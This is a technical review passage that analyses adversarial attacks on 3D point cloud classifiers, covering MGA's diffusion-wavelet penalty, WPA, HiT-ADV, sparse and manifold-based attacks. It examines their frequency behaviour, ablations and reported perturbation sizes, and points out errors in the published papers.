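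On the grid, the GSDA++ penalty ranks the changes in the wrong order. The penalty is the full 0.32 for the lift and the slide but less than 0.02 for the egg box, because nearly all of the egg box lies above the cutoff. *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack via Spectral-aware Admix* (Hu, Liu and Hu, 2024) presents a later attack that also protects low frequencies. The attack mixes in coefficients from objects of other classes, keeping 90% of the original at the lowest 32 frequencies and 25% at the rest. This mixing is hard to interpret because every cloud has its own graph and its own eigenvectors, whose signs are arbitrary, so the 50th coefficients of a chair and an airplane needn't describe similar features. The attack also retains three ordinary distance penalties.

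The best evidence for hiding changes at high frequencies comes from *PWAVEP*, which divided the spectrum into ten bands and put a change with an L2 norm of 2 into each in turn. Chamfer distance hardly varied, but earth mover's distance fell steadily as the frequency rose. *PWAVEP* concludes that high-frequency changes are less noticeable. However, a norm of 2 moves each point by about 0.06, far enough for points that move in different directions to end up near one another's old positions, which lowers the earth mover's distance. With the smaller movements on the grid, the egg box and the lift have the same earth mover's distance.

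In *PWAVEP*'s pictures, the low-frequency change visibly distorts the object, while the high-frequency change resembles fine surface noise. Someone who sees only the altered object may well find the high-frequency change more noticeable, because a slightly wider chair still looks ordinary but a rough seat looks wrong even without the original for comparison. High-frequency changes are also easier to filter out. A simple low-pass filter raised DGCNN's accuracy under GSDA from 0% to 84%.

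### Where on the object the change lies

Even a good choice of weights leaves a second problem, which is that each coefficient is a sum over the whole cloud:

$$\hat\delta_k = \sum_i u_k(i)\, \delta_i$$

Changing one coefficient therefore moves points all over the object, and moving one point changes nearly every coefficient. On the grid, no coefficient holds more than 0.4% of the spike's squared length. *PWAVEP* objects to filtering with the global transform for the same reason, since removing a local change that has spread across the spectrum also distorts clean parts of the shape.

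The coefficients together record where a change lies, since the inverse transform recovers every displacement, but a penalty on their sizes discards that information. If an attacker confines the egg box to a block of 8 by 8 points in the middle of the grid and makes its bumps four times as high, the L2 norm is still 0.32 and the Laplacian energy falls from 0.79 to 0.77. But the links inside the block tilt by 63 degrees instead of 27, and the rest of the table is untouched. To penalise the concentrated damage more heavily, an attack needs filters that measure roughness around each point separately.

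## Constraining each region with local spectral filters

*Explicitly Perceiving and Preserving the Local Geometric Structures* (Liu and Hu, 2024) introduces the Multi-grained Geometry-aware Attack (MGA), which uses filters that work outward from each point instead of a transform of the whole cloud. Liu and Hu, who had earlier built the normal-direction attack ITA, object that global distances, and even surface terms such as GeoA³'s, treat all points alike, although an airplane's nose, engines and tail have different shapes. MGA compares the clean and altered clouds through ten filters of different reach, and its objective contains no Chamfer or Hausdorff term. The filters measure change locally, but MGA adds up their outputs in a way that discards most of the local information.

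### Filters built from smoothing

MGA links each point to its ten nearest neighbours. It divides each entry of the adjacency matrix $A$ by the square roots of the link counts of the two points it connects, giving $\tilde A = D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, and then builds the "lazy diffusion operator".

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}(I + \tilde A)$$

If every point has exactly ten links, applying T to the heights of the points replaces each height with half its old value plus half the average height of its neighbours. T is called "lazy" because a random walker who follows it stays put half the time and otherwise steps to a random neighbour. Applying T again smooths the heights further, and after k rounds each point's height depends on points up to k links away.

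The filters measure what successive amounts of smoothing remove:

$$\Psi_0 = I - T, \qquad \Psi_m = T^{2^{m-1}} - T^{2^m} \quad (m \ge 1)$$

The filter I − T returns the detail that one round of smoothing removes, and the scale-5 filter returns the detail removed between rounds 16 and 32.

On the flat grid, a point's ten nearest neighbours are the four adjacent points, the four diagonal ones and two of the four that lie two steps away along a row or column. This example uses the two in the same row as the point. One round of smoothing lowers the 0.45 spike to 0.225 and raises each of its ten neighbours to 0.0225. I − T therefore returns 0.225 at the spike, −0.0225 at the neighbours and zero everywhere else. Unlike the graph Fourier coefficients, this output shows exactly where the spike is.

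Such filters are called diffusion wavelets. Gama, Ribeiro and Bruna (2018), in *Diffusion Scattering Transforms on Graphs*, used the same operator and filters to extract features from data on graphs. Gao, Wolf and Hirn (2018), in *Geometric Scattering for Graph Data Analysis*, used a close relative. They note as practical advantages that the filters need no eigenvectors and that the number of smoothing rounds directly controls how far each filter reaches. Squaring T ten times gives T to the power 1,024, the highest power that scale 10 requires.

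At large scales the filters are hardly local. On the grid, 32 rounds spread a point's value over about four spacings, but 1,024 rounds spread it over about 23, and the grid is only 32 points wide.

### The first filter is high-pass

The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, $I - \tilde A$, serve as frequencies here. They run from 0 to 2, unlike those of the plain Laplacian. At a normalised frequency ν, one round of smoothing multiplies the signal by

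$$t = 1 - \frac{\nu}{2}$$

so I − T multiplies it by 1 − t, and the scale-m filter by $t^{2^{m-1}} - t^{2^m}$. At frequency 0.1, t is 0.95. The first filter gives 0.05 and the scale-5 filter gives $0.95^{16} - 0.95^{32}$, or about 0.25. At frequency 1.9, t is 0.05, and the same two filters give 0.95 and practically 0.

| | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.1 | ν = 1.0 | ν = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I − T | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
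| Scale 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Scale 3 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Scale 5 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale 8 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squares, scales 1 to 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Sum of squares with I − T added | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

I − T is thus a high-pass filter, and each larger scale passes a lower frequency band. Liu and Hu reverse this: they call I − T low-pass, say it preserves the object's outline, and assign finer detail to the higher scales. The literature on diffusion wavelets supports the high-pass reading. Gama and colleagues describe I − T as the finest scale, equal to half the normalised Laplacian, and the later filters as coarser. Gao and colleagues state that T itself is low-pass and that smaller wavelet scales recover higher frequencies. *Uncovering the Folding Landscape of RNA Secondary Structure with Deep Graph Embeddings* (2020)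 also classes the identity minus a power of the diffusion operator as high-pass.

The wrong label doesn't change what the code does, because MGA weights all its filters equally, but it would mislead anyone who adjusted the weights. A tester who kept only I − T to protect an object's outline would instead protect the object from roughness and let the outline bend.

The last column of the table is an extreme case. Gama and colleagues note, in effect, that the frequency reaches 2 only if the points split into two groups with every link running from one group to the other. Ten-neighbour graphs contain many triangles, so their points can't be split this way, and the frequencies on the grid stop at about 1.4. The egg box has a frequency of only 0.8 on the grid because six of each point's ten neighbours are at the same height as the point.

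### What the penalty measures

MGA applies each filter to the x, y and z coordinates of both clouds and penalises the squared difference between the outputs:

$$\lVert \Psi_m P - \Psi_m P' \rVert^2$$

Here P is the clean cloud and P' the altered one. The objective is the cross-entropy loss for the target class plus λ times the average of these penalties, with λ set to 1.0. The search runs Adam for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The defaults are 10 neighbours, 10 scales and 4 layers, where a layer is a further round of filtering.

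Liu and Hu build the filters from the clean cloud and compare the outputs of "the same filter bank", so the filters presumably stay fixed during the search. In that case the clean coordinates cancel. The difference between the two outputs is just the filter applied to the displacements δ, and in terms of graph frequencies one layer of penalties adds up to

$$\sum_m \lVert \Psi_m \delta \rVert^2 = \sum_k w(\nu_k)\, \lVert \hat\delta_k \rVert^2, \qquad w(\nu) = \sum_m \psi_m(\nu)^2$$

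where $\psi_m(\nu)$ is the response of filter m at frequency ν. This is a squared norm with one weight per frequency, the same form as the spectral bounds in the previous section.

The penalty therefore loses the location of a change. Each filter output belongs to a particular point, but squaring the outputs and summing them over all points leaves only the total at each frequency. The concentrated egg box from the previous section, confined to a block of 8 by 8 points, has far steeper links than the full one, yet its MGA penalty differs from the full one's by less than a quarter. Summing fourth powers instead of squares would make the concentrated version's penalty roughly 16 times the full one's. Penalising the largest output would also keep some of the local information.

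The object's shape affects the penalty only through the graph, whose links all have weight 1. A flat sheet and a gently curved one with the same links get identical filters. MGA therefore can't directly distinguish a smooth wing from a complicated engine, although that distinction motivated it.

Another problem is that the penalty is practically a multiple of the plain squared L2 norm from frequency 0.01 to 0.1. The sums of squares in the table, which give the weight at each frequency, are almost constant over that range because each filter responds to a band about half as high as the one before it and the bands overlap evenly. At high frequencies the weight depends on whether the penalty includes I − T. Without it, the roughest changes get the lowest weight. The paper's discussion includes I − T in the penalty, but its formulas number the filters from 1 to M, which leaves I − T out.

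The next table gives the one-layer penalty on the grid before averaging, ignoring the grid's edges. It also includes a gentle bend with the same L2 norm as the egg box. In the bend, one edge of the patch rises by 0.014, the opposite edge sinks by the same amount, and the surface between them follows half a wave.

| Change | Scales 1 to 10 | With I − T added | Steepest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.020 | 0.075 | 85° |
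| Egg box | 0.013 | 0.029 | 27° |
| Gentle bend | 0.014 | 0.014 | 2° |
| Lift | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| Slide | 0 | 0 | 0° |

MGA separates the egg box from the lift and the slide, but barely from the bend. With I − T, the penalty for the egg box is twice that for the bend. Without I − T, it is slightly smaller than that for the bend, even though hardly anyone would notice the bend. Laplacian energy is simpler to compute and distinguishes the two far more sharply.

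MGA barely penalises rigid shifts. Gama and colleagues show that the filters give zero response only to a displacement proportional to the square root of each point's number of links. If half the points had 10 links and the others 14, less than 1% of a uniform lift's squared length would fall outside that pattern, so the penalty would still be very small. *Learnable Filters for Geometric Scattering Modules* (2022) describes a full filter bank that also contains a pure low-pass filter, which would penalise such shifts. MGA omits this filter, which is reasonable because moving a whole object leaves its shape intact.

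Leaving shifts unpenalized is less reasonable if the graph is disconnected, because each piece can then shift on its own. If no edges link the points on a lampshade to those on the stand, the attack could move the shade sideways as a unit with almost no penalty. A tester can check for this by counting the graph's connected components before the search.

### Two versions of the layers

The scales cover different frequency bands, and the layers are supposed to reveal progressively finer detail within a region. The text and the formulas describe them differently.

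According to the text, layer l has $M^l$ sets of coefficients, because all M filters process every output of the previous layer. Ten filters and four layers make 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 sets. This is the branching structure of a scattering transform, which Ioannidis, Chen and Giannakis (2020), in *Efficient and Stable Graph Scattering Transforms via Pruning*, set out in detail. The printed formula for a coefficient, however, only applies one filter to its own output:

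$$\Phi_{m,l}(P) = (\Psi_m)^l P$$

That makes 10 sets per layer and 40 in all. The formula for the full penalty still sums up to $M^l$, so in layer 4 it includes a scale of 10,000, where the filter's output is practically zero.

If the formula for the coefficients is right, the extra layers contribute very little. The filters from scale 1 upward have a response of at most 0.25, so their squared response is at most 0.0625 in the first layer, 0.004 in the second and 0.0002 in the third. Three extra layers therefore add no more than 7% to the penalty. Repeated filtering narrows the band around the filter's peak frequency and widens the filter's reach, but it doesn't reveal finer detail. At scale 2, the reach grows from 4 links in the first layer to 16 in the fourth.

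With the branching structure, there are many more coefficients but not much more information. The filters commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, so only 715 of the 10,000 combinations in layer 4 are distinct. Writing S for the sum of the squared filters, the penalty for all four layers before averaging is

$$\delta^\top (S + S^2 + S^3 + S^4)\, \delta$$

Gama and colleagues prove that one layer of filters cannot increase a signal's total squared length, so four layers can at most quadruple the single-layer penalty at any frequency. Where the sum of squares is 0.17, the four-layer penalty is only 1.2 times the single-layer penalty.

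Proper scattering transforms apply a nonlinear step between layers, usually the absolute value. Ioannidis and colleagues explain that this step redistributes the signal over the spectrum, which gives later filters new frequency content to respond to. MGA's formulas contain no such step. Adding one would change which perturbations are penalized most, but it wouldn't make the later layers dominate, because taking absolute values never increases the difference between two numbers.

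Liu and Hu chose 10 scales over 12 because 12 took much longer, which suggests that their code follows the branching version. Going from 10 to 12 scales would increase the number of sets from 11,110 to 22,620 with branching, but only from 40 to 48 under the coefficient formula. Anyone reimplementing MGA with branching could avoid nearly all of that computation by computing S once. If the code includes a nonlinear step, this shortcut fails, but pruning should help. Ioannidis and colleagues keep a branch only if a filter passes on more than a set share of its input's squared length, 1% in their experiments. In an authorship identification test, their diffusion-wavelet version used 61 features instead of 781 and was about as accurate. For the egg box, only I − T and scales 1, 2 and 3 would pass the 1% threshold in the first layer.

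The averaging also complicates reimplementation. The printed penalty divides by 11,110, so with λ at 1.0, a spike of 0.45 would add less than 0.0001 to the loss. The cross-entropy loss typically falls by several units during a successful attack, so this penalty would be too small to hold the points in place. The code probably sums the penalties or scales them differently, so the paper's λ is not a safe starting point.

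### Perturbation sizes

Liu and Hu ran MGA as a targeted attack on PointNet, DGCNN and PointConv. It succeeded on every cloud from both ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart. The next table compares it on ModelNet40 with GSDA, SI-Adv and IFGM, an older attack that follows the gradient.

| Attack | PointNet: Chamfer | Hausdorff | DGCNN: Chamfer | Hausdorff | PointConv: Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
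| IFGM | 0.0009 | 0.0226 | 0.0007 | 0.0137 | 0.0005 | 0.0122 |
| GSDA | 0.0007 | 0.0031 | 0.0014 | 0.0140 | 0.0017 | 0.0218 |
| SI-Adv | 0.0002 | 0.0205 | 0.0004 | 0.0054 | 0.0003 | 0.0116 |
| MGA | 0.0001 | 0.0046 | 0.0002 | 0.0049 | 0.0002 | 0.0085 |

MGA had the smallest distances in every column except Hausdorff distance on PointNet, where GSDA's was smaller. On ShapeNetPart, MGA's Chamfer distances were 0.0003 to 0.0004 and its Hausdorff distances were 0.0084 to 0.0118. IFGM had a slightly lower Chamfer distance on PointConv for that dataset, 0.0002, but its Hausdorff distance was more than four times MGA's.

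The Chamfer figures have only one significant digit. A printed 0.0001 can mean anything from 0.00005 to 0.00015, and 0.0002 can mean 0.00015 to 0.00025, so MGA's true value on PointNet may be a fifth of SI-Adv's or nearly the same. The fourfold difference in Hausdorff distance is stronger evidence. Liu and Hu give no formula for either distance, but the Hausdorff values are probably squared. If they were not, no point would be farther than 0.0046 from the other cloud, and the Chamfer distance could not exceed about 0.00004, which is too small to round to 0.0001. If they are squared, the farthest point on PointNet was about 0.07 away and a typical one about 0.007. The larger distance is well over half the usual spacing between points, and a viewer might well notice it if it runs along the normal.

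GSDA's row seems to contain misplaced digits, since the longer GSDA paper gives 0.0104 and 0.1401 for DGCNN instead. If this is an error, it makes GSDA look better than it was, which puts MGA at a disadvantage in the comparison.

A bigger problem is that Liu and Hu argue that Chamfer and Hausdorff distances measure shape poorly, then use only those two to judge how well MGA preserves shape. They don't report curvature mismatch, a regularity score or a viewer study. The pictures of altered clouds look good, but a few selected pictures are weak evidence. The distances show that MGA found small perturbations, but not that it preserved local geometry better than another attack with equally small ones would have.

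### What the ablations support

All the ablations used PointNet, and every version of the attack succeeded on every cloud. The results of the ablation on scales closely match the frequency analysis. In the table below, the second column gives the one-layer weight at frequency 0.01, calculated from the filters, and the other two columns give the published distances.

| Scales | Weight at ν = 0.01 | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
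|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0048 | 0.0630 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.0019 | 0.0283 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.0009 | 0.0135 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.0002 | 0.0069 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.0001 | 0.0046 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.0001 | 0.0043 |

With only two scales, gradual bends of the whole object are barely penalized, so the search can presumably use large ones. Each added scale extends the penalty to lower frequencies, until all are covered. Gama and colleagues' rule sets the largest useful scale from the graph's lowest non-zero frequency, and on the grid it gives exactly 10. The scales that reduced the Chamfer distance from 0.0048 to 0.0001 have the widest reach, so most of the improvement seems to come from restraining global movement, though Liu and Hu credit it to the additional local structures that more scales can capture.

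The test of filter types supports the same conclusion. Diffusion wavelets gave a Chamfer distance of 0.0001 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.0046, compared with 0.0003 and 0.0079 for tight Hann wavelets and 0.0008 and 0.0128 for monic cubic wavelets. The two alternatives are built from a kernel, which is a function of frequency. *Unlearning Graph Classifiers with Limited Data Resources* (2022) describes how scaling and translating the kernel produces the monic cubic filter bank. Liu and Hu conclude that diffusion wavelets suit graph data better, although all three families were designed for graphs.

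Tight Hann wavelets form a tight frame, which Ioannidis and colleagues define as a filter bank whose squared outputs add up to a fixed multiple of the squared input, for any input. With a complete tight Hann bank, the one-layer penalty is therefore a fixed multiple of the squared L2 norm of the displacements, and branching into further layers only changes the multiple. Liu and Hu seem to have tested a plain L2 penalty without intending to, and it beat GSDA's Chamfer distance on PointNet. This fits the results of the L2-only attack in *Eidos*. The diffusion filters did better than the Hann bank, but changing the bank also changes the overall size of the penalty. Liu and Hu don't report adjusting λ for each bank, so part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty.

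The results for layers are harder to explain. Going from one layer to four reduced the Chamfer distance from 0.0021 to 0.0001 and the Hausdorff distance from 0.0317 to 0.0046. A fifth layer changed almost nothing. Under the paper's formulas, three extra layers make the summed penalty at most four times as large, and the averaged penalty much smaller. Either change seems unlikely to reduce the Chamfer distance twentyfold. When Liu and Hu raised λ tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0, the Chamfer distance fell only from 0.0006 to 0.0001, and another tenfold increase raised it to 0.0002. The evidence that extra layers help is therefore a single table whose results the published method doesn't explain. The code may rebuild the filters from the altered cloud or include a step that the paper leaves out.

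The number of neighbours made little difference. The Chamfer distance was 0.0001 for 5, 10, 20 and 40 neighbours, and the Hausdorff distance stayed between 0.0046 and 0.0061.

### After MGA

Later the same year, Liu helped develop another wavelet attack, which returned to Chamfer and Hausdorff penalties. In *Hiding Imperceptible Noise in Curvature-Aware Patches for 3D Point Cloud Attack*, Yang, Liu and colleagues use the wavelets only to choose which surface patches to alter. On PointNet, their Chamfer distance of 0.0004 was higher than MGA's, but their Hausdorff distance of 0.0020 was lower. They cite MGA but don't compare their attack with it. In their supplement, they repeat the claim that a larger wavelet scale means a higher frequency band.

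Other researchers have not adopted MGA as a standard baseline. Tang and colleagues did not compare it with their point-to-surface field. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) compares nine earlier attacks on PointNet by success rate and by local measures such as curvature and the evenness of the points. It includes GeoA³ and SI-Adv but not MGA, although the comparison would have been a good test of MGA's main claim. GeoA³ and SI-Adv are therefore better choices for a tester who wants a well-studied reference point.

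Later work has used local filters for defence. *PWAVEP* (2026) applies graph wavelets to a suspect cloud and measures how strongly the classifier's loss depends on each point's fine-scale coefficients. It ranks the points by combining this with a measure of how unusual the spacing around each one is, then deletes the top 1% and filters the next 9%. Because it ranks points individually, it uses the local information that MGA's sum discards. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) returns to the global graph Fourier transform, divides each cloud into overlapping frequency bands and classifies each band separately.

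## Choosing which points move and in what coordinates

A penalty such as MGA's allows any movement but raises the loss for bad ones. An attack can instead rule out some movements before the search starts. ITA restricts each point to moving along its normal, and SI-Adv restricts it to its tangent plane. An attacker can also choose which points may move, or describe the cloud in coordinates that make smooth or small changes easier than ragged ones.

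### The Wavelet Patches Attack

The Wavelet Patches Attack (WPA), by Yang and colleagues, lets only about half of the points move. It chooses them as follows:

1. Link each point to its ten nearest neighbours.
2. For each point i, take a signal that is 1 at i and 0 everywhere else, and pass it through a filter that keeps one band of graph frequencies. The result is a wavelet centred on i, with large values nearby that fade with distance.
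3. Cut out a patch around i by keeping every point where the wavelet's absolute value exceeds 0.00001.
4. Find distinctive points on the surface with Intrinsic Shape Signatures (ISS), an older geometric method, and keep only the patches centred on them.
5. Compute the curvature of each remaining patch and rank the patches.
6. Free the points in the flattest patches to slide along the surface, or those in the most curved patches to move along their normals.

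The last step consists of two separate attacks. One slides points along the surface in smooth patches and the other moves points along the surface normal in sharp patches, so no altered cloud combines the two. Within the chosen patches, the search still relies on Chamfer and Hausdorff penalties.

The wavelets contribute less than the attack's name suggests. The signal in step 2 contains no coordinates, so the wavelet depends only on the graph, and gently bending a flat sheet would hardly change it. All the information about curvature comes from step 5. The patches are probably close to those made by taking every point within a few links of the centre. Yang and colleagues got nearly the same distances with three wavelet kernels, which fits this reading, but they didn't test these simpler patches.

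WPA gives each free point a single number to adjust, which suits movement along the normal. For sliding, WPA adds the two tangent eigenvectors and moves the point back and forth along their sum. The signs of eigenvectors are arbitrary, and on a flat patch so is their orientation within the plane, so neighbouring points may slide along unrelated lines. The sharp version's weakness is that it depends on normals where they are hardest to estimate. The printed covariance matrix also has a reversed sign, so in a reimplementation that copies it, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue would point in the direction of greatest spread instead of along the normal.

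Both versions fooled all four classifiers on every cloud, in both ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart. On PointNet with ModelNet40, their Chamfer and Hausdorff distances were the same. If the Chamfer distance adds both directions, the moved half of the points typically ended up about 0.02 from the nearest clean point. On DGCNN, the flat version had smaller Chamfer and Hausdorff distances, at 0.0006 and 0.0043, compared with 0.0008 and 0.0069 for the sharp version.

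An ablation on PointNet suggests that the choice of centres matters most. With random centres, random patches and free directions, the Chamfer distance was 0.00125. Using ISS centres cut it to 0.00064. Restricting the attack to the most curved patches and moving points only along the surface normal cut it further to 0.00044, while using the flattest patches and sliding points along the surface gave 0.00045. Both variants changed the patches and the direction together, so the ablation can't separate their effects. Since opposite choices of curvature gave nearly the same improvement, the cause may be something they share, such as using one number per point to describe its movement.

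### Smooth deformations in complex regions

HiT-ADV, introduced in *Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024), bends the surface around a few chosen centres. It scores every point on two equally weighted measures. One is saliency, the point's contribution to the correct label. The other is the standard deviation of GeoA³'s curvature estimate among the point's neighbours, which is meant to find complicated surfaces. The attack spreads candidate regions over the object, takes the highest-scoring point in each, and keeps the best of those as centres.

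Each centre $\tilde p_i$ has a displacement $\delta_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and the search adjusts both. Every point of the cloud then moves by a weighted average of the centres' displacements:

$$p'_j = p_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,\delta_i, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{-\lVert \tilde p_i - p_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\lVert \tilde p_l - p_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_l^2}}$$

Neighbouring points have similar weights, so they move together, and a lone spike is practically impossible. But the formula doesn't confine the deformation to complex regions, because the weights at each point add up to 1 however far it is from the centres.

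Suppose two centres lie 1 apart on a flat surface, both with a width of 0.2, and one rises by 0.05 while the other sinks by 0.05. A point 0.5 beyond the rising centre also rises by 0.05. Without the division in the formula, it would rise by only 0.002. The surface is steepest halfway between the centres, where it tilts by 32 degrees, and that spot may well be smooth. With a width of 0.5, the tilt is only 6 degrees. HiT-ADV has a penalty that favours wide kernels, which should reduce the tilt, and another that makes kernels narrower at complex centres than at smooth ones.

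HiT-ADV fooled PointNet and DGCNN on every cloud from both datasets. Lou and colleagues measure distortion mainly by how much the local spread of curvature changes. On PointNet with ModelNet40, HiT-ADV scored 0.47 on this measure, compared with 0.95 for Xiang and colleagues' attack and 1.71 for GeoA³. Removing the penalty that ties the kernel widths to complexity raised HiT-ADV's score to 0.88.

*EIA* (Wang, Peng et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to individual points. It concentrates the perturbation at edges, where the points' geometric and semantic features change abruptly, and suppresses movement elsewhere.

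### Do viewers overlook changes in busy regions?

Lou and colleagues argue that people know what a smooth surface should look like but have no firm expectation of a complicated surface's exact shape. This is plausible for a potted plant, since nobody knows where each leaf should be. But they call the idea an intuition, and their comparison table measures curvature and point spacing, not what people see. *PWAVEP* later describes their attack, HiT-ADV, as "ensuring that shape variations remain visually imperceptible", without a similar caution.

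The argument is much weaker for edges. The surface changes abruptly at the rim of a table, but viewers expect the rim to be straight, and a few displaced points would make it look uneven. Rims and corners also often form the object's outline, and Wen and colleagues cite perception research in which outlines are one of the cues people use to perceive shape. This counts against EIA's premise that viewers tolerate more distortion at edges, at least for edges seen against the background.

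HiT-ADV's score doesn't distinguish the rim from the plant either. At a clean right-angled edge, the curvature estimate jumps from near zero on the faces to a high value along the crease, so its standard deviation is large. In the interior of the egg box, every point has the same estimate, about 0.17, so the standard deviation is zero. By this score, a uniformly rough surface counts as simple and a crisp edge as complex, which is usually the opposite of what one wants for hiding small changes.

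WPA comes closest to comparing flat and busy regions, and its sharp version needed at least as much movement as its flat version. This measures how hard the classifier was to fool from each region, not how visible the changes were. A proper test of visibility would move the same number of points by the same distance in the same direction, once in flat regions and once in busy ones, and have people pick out the altered objects.

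### Moving a small, chosen subset

Kim and colleagues penalised the number of moved points, and *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (Arya, Naderi and Kasaei, 2021) capped it. The sparse cooperative attack in *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues) is also designed to find points that are more effective together than separately. It starts with the 256 points that have the largest gradients, uses the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) to build up a subset, and runs Xiang and colleagues' search on that subset alone.

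A candidate joins the subset if the Hessian stays positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction. If A is the block for the points already chosen, C the block for the candidate and B the block for their interaction, the condition is

$$C - B^\top A^{-1} B \succ 0$$

up to a tiny tolerance. But this is not a test for cooperation. Take two points with one coordinate each, and let A and C both be 2. The left side is then 2 − B²/2. It is largest when B is 0 and the points don't interact at all, and the candidate fails once B reaches 2 in either direction. Interaction can only count against a candidate, whether it would help the attack or hinder it. The printed definition of cooperation has a further error, since its inequality runs opposite to the one that a convex loss satisfies.

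The attack still succeeded on every ModelNet40 cloud, moving an average of 34 points on PointNet and 62 on DGCNN. In the same comparison, Kim and colleagues' attack moved about as many points on PointNet but succeeded less often, and on DGCNN it moved 138 points and succeeded on 73.6% of clouds. Tang, Hao and colleagues tuned their own attack for maximum success but left the older sparse attacks at their published settings, which explains some of the gap. They also show that their quick selection does as well as analysing the full Hessian, in about an eighth of the time. They don't compare it with taking the 34 points with the largest gradients, so the gradient screening may account for most of the attack's performance.

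Their test of subset sizes on PointNet shows the drawbacks of moving fewer points. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages, assuming the Hausdorff distances are squared.

| Points moved | Success | L2 norm | Movement per point | Farthest from clean cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 0.449 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.440 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
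| 10 | 98.7% | 0.443 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 99.2% | 0.476 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| about 34 | 100% | 0.521 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The L2 norm of the perturbation hardly changes with the number of points moved, so the distance each point moves is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Even when 34 points move, each one moves by most of the usual 0.11 spacing between points. The L2-only attack in *Eidos*, which could move all the points, needed to move each one by only about 0.002.

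### Stretching a flat sheet

Instead of choosing which points to move, an attacker can change the coordinates used for the search. *Deep Manifold Attack on Point Clouds via Parameter Plane Stretching* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats the object's surface as a flat sheet that a neural network has folded into shape. This network, an autoencoder, compresses the cloud into a code, and its decoder uses the code to fold a grid of 45 by 45 points into a copy of the object. A second network shifts 16 control points on the flat sheet, and a thin plate spline spreads the shifts smoothly over the grid. The decoder then folds the stretched grid into the adversarial cloud.

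The second network describes each stretch with only 32 numbers, two for each control point. The attack fooled PointNet on 93.8% of ModelNet40 clouds and DGCNN on 97.5%. It replaces all the original points with 2,025 new ones. On ShapeNetPart, the Hausdorff distance for attacks against PointNet was 0.033. This distance is squared, so the largest gap was typically about 0.18, far more than the dense attacks need.

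How the stretching changes the shape is less clear. If the decoder were a perfect map from the sheet to the surface, stretching within the sheet would only slide points along the original surface, as SI-Adv tries to do. New shapes can arise where the stretched grid extends past the old border, or from the decoder itself, because training fixes only the encoder and classifier and the decoder can learn deformations. Some of the wrong labels may come from poor copying, since a single sheet can't reproduce a mug handle without covering the hole or tearing. The published success rates don't include a control for how often the classifier mislabels unstretched copies.

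*Manifold Constraints for Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original points and uses the second set of coordinates only to measure distortion. It maps the cloud one-to-one onto a simple shape, such as a sphere, and penalises changes there. A sphere has no hole either, so objects with handles are still hard to map this way.

Other attacks use different representations. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the medial axis, a kind of skeleton inside the shape. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* openly accepts small, plausible changes of shape so that the attack works on more classifiers.

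### Barycentric coordinates in lattice cells

Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible 3D Point Cloud Attacks on Lattice-based Barycentric Coordinates*, avoid mapping the whole object at once. They divide the space around it into tetrahedra and describe each point by its position within its own cell. A point's barycentric coordinates are four weights that add up to 1 and give the point as a weighted average of the cell's corners:

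$$p = b_0 v_0 + b_1 v_1 + b_2 v_2 + b_3 v_3$$

In a cell with corners at (0, 0, 0), (0.2, 0, 0), (0, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2), the point (0.05, 0.05, 0.02) has weights (0.40, 0.25, 0.25, 0.10). Raising the point by 0.01 changes the weights to (0.35, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15), a change of length 0.071. Sliding it by 0.01 along the first axis instead gives (0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.10), also a change of length 0.071. Real lattice cells have a different shape, but the arithmetic is the same.

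The method averages these lengths within each cell and adds the sum of the averages to an existing attack as a penalty. Although described as a constraint, the penalty sets no hard limit. It also doesn't compare neighbours. As long as each point keeps its original cell, moving it up or down by the same distance changes the weights by the same length, so the egg box and the lift get the same penalty.

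Where a cell's points are dense or strongly curved, the method splits the cell by joining the centre of its points to the four corners. If that centre is at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) in the example, the point falls into a new, flat cell along the bottom. Raising the point by 0.01 now changes the weights by 0.235, more than three times as much as before, while the slide still changes them by 0.071. If the point had fallen into a cell against one of the sides, a sideways movement could have produced the larger change. How much the weights change for a movement in a given direction therefore depends on the cell, not on the surface. Splitting generally restricts movement more in curved regions, the reverse of what HiT-ADV and EIA aim for.

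The results are nevertheless among the best for small perturbations. With the penalty added, IFGM, the older gradient attack, still had a 100% success rate on all four classifiers tested. The average L2 norm of the perturbation was 0.245 on PointNet and 0.318 on DGCNN, compared with 0.366 and 0.619 for the point-to-surface field. The two methods were tested separately, but both sets of tests gave identical figures for the shared baselines. A norm of 0.318 spread evenly over the cloud moves each point by about 0.01. The curvature mismatch on DGCNN was 0.0026, about half that of the point-to-surface field.

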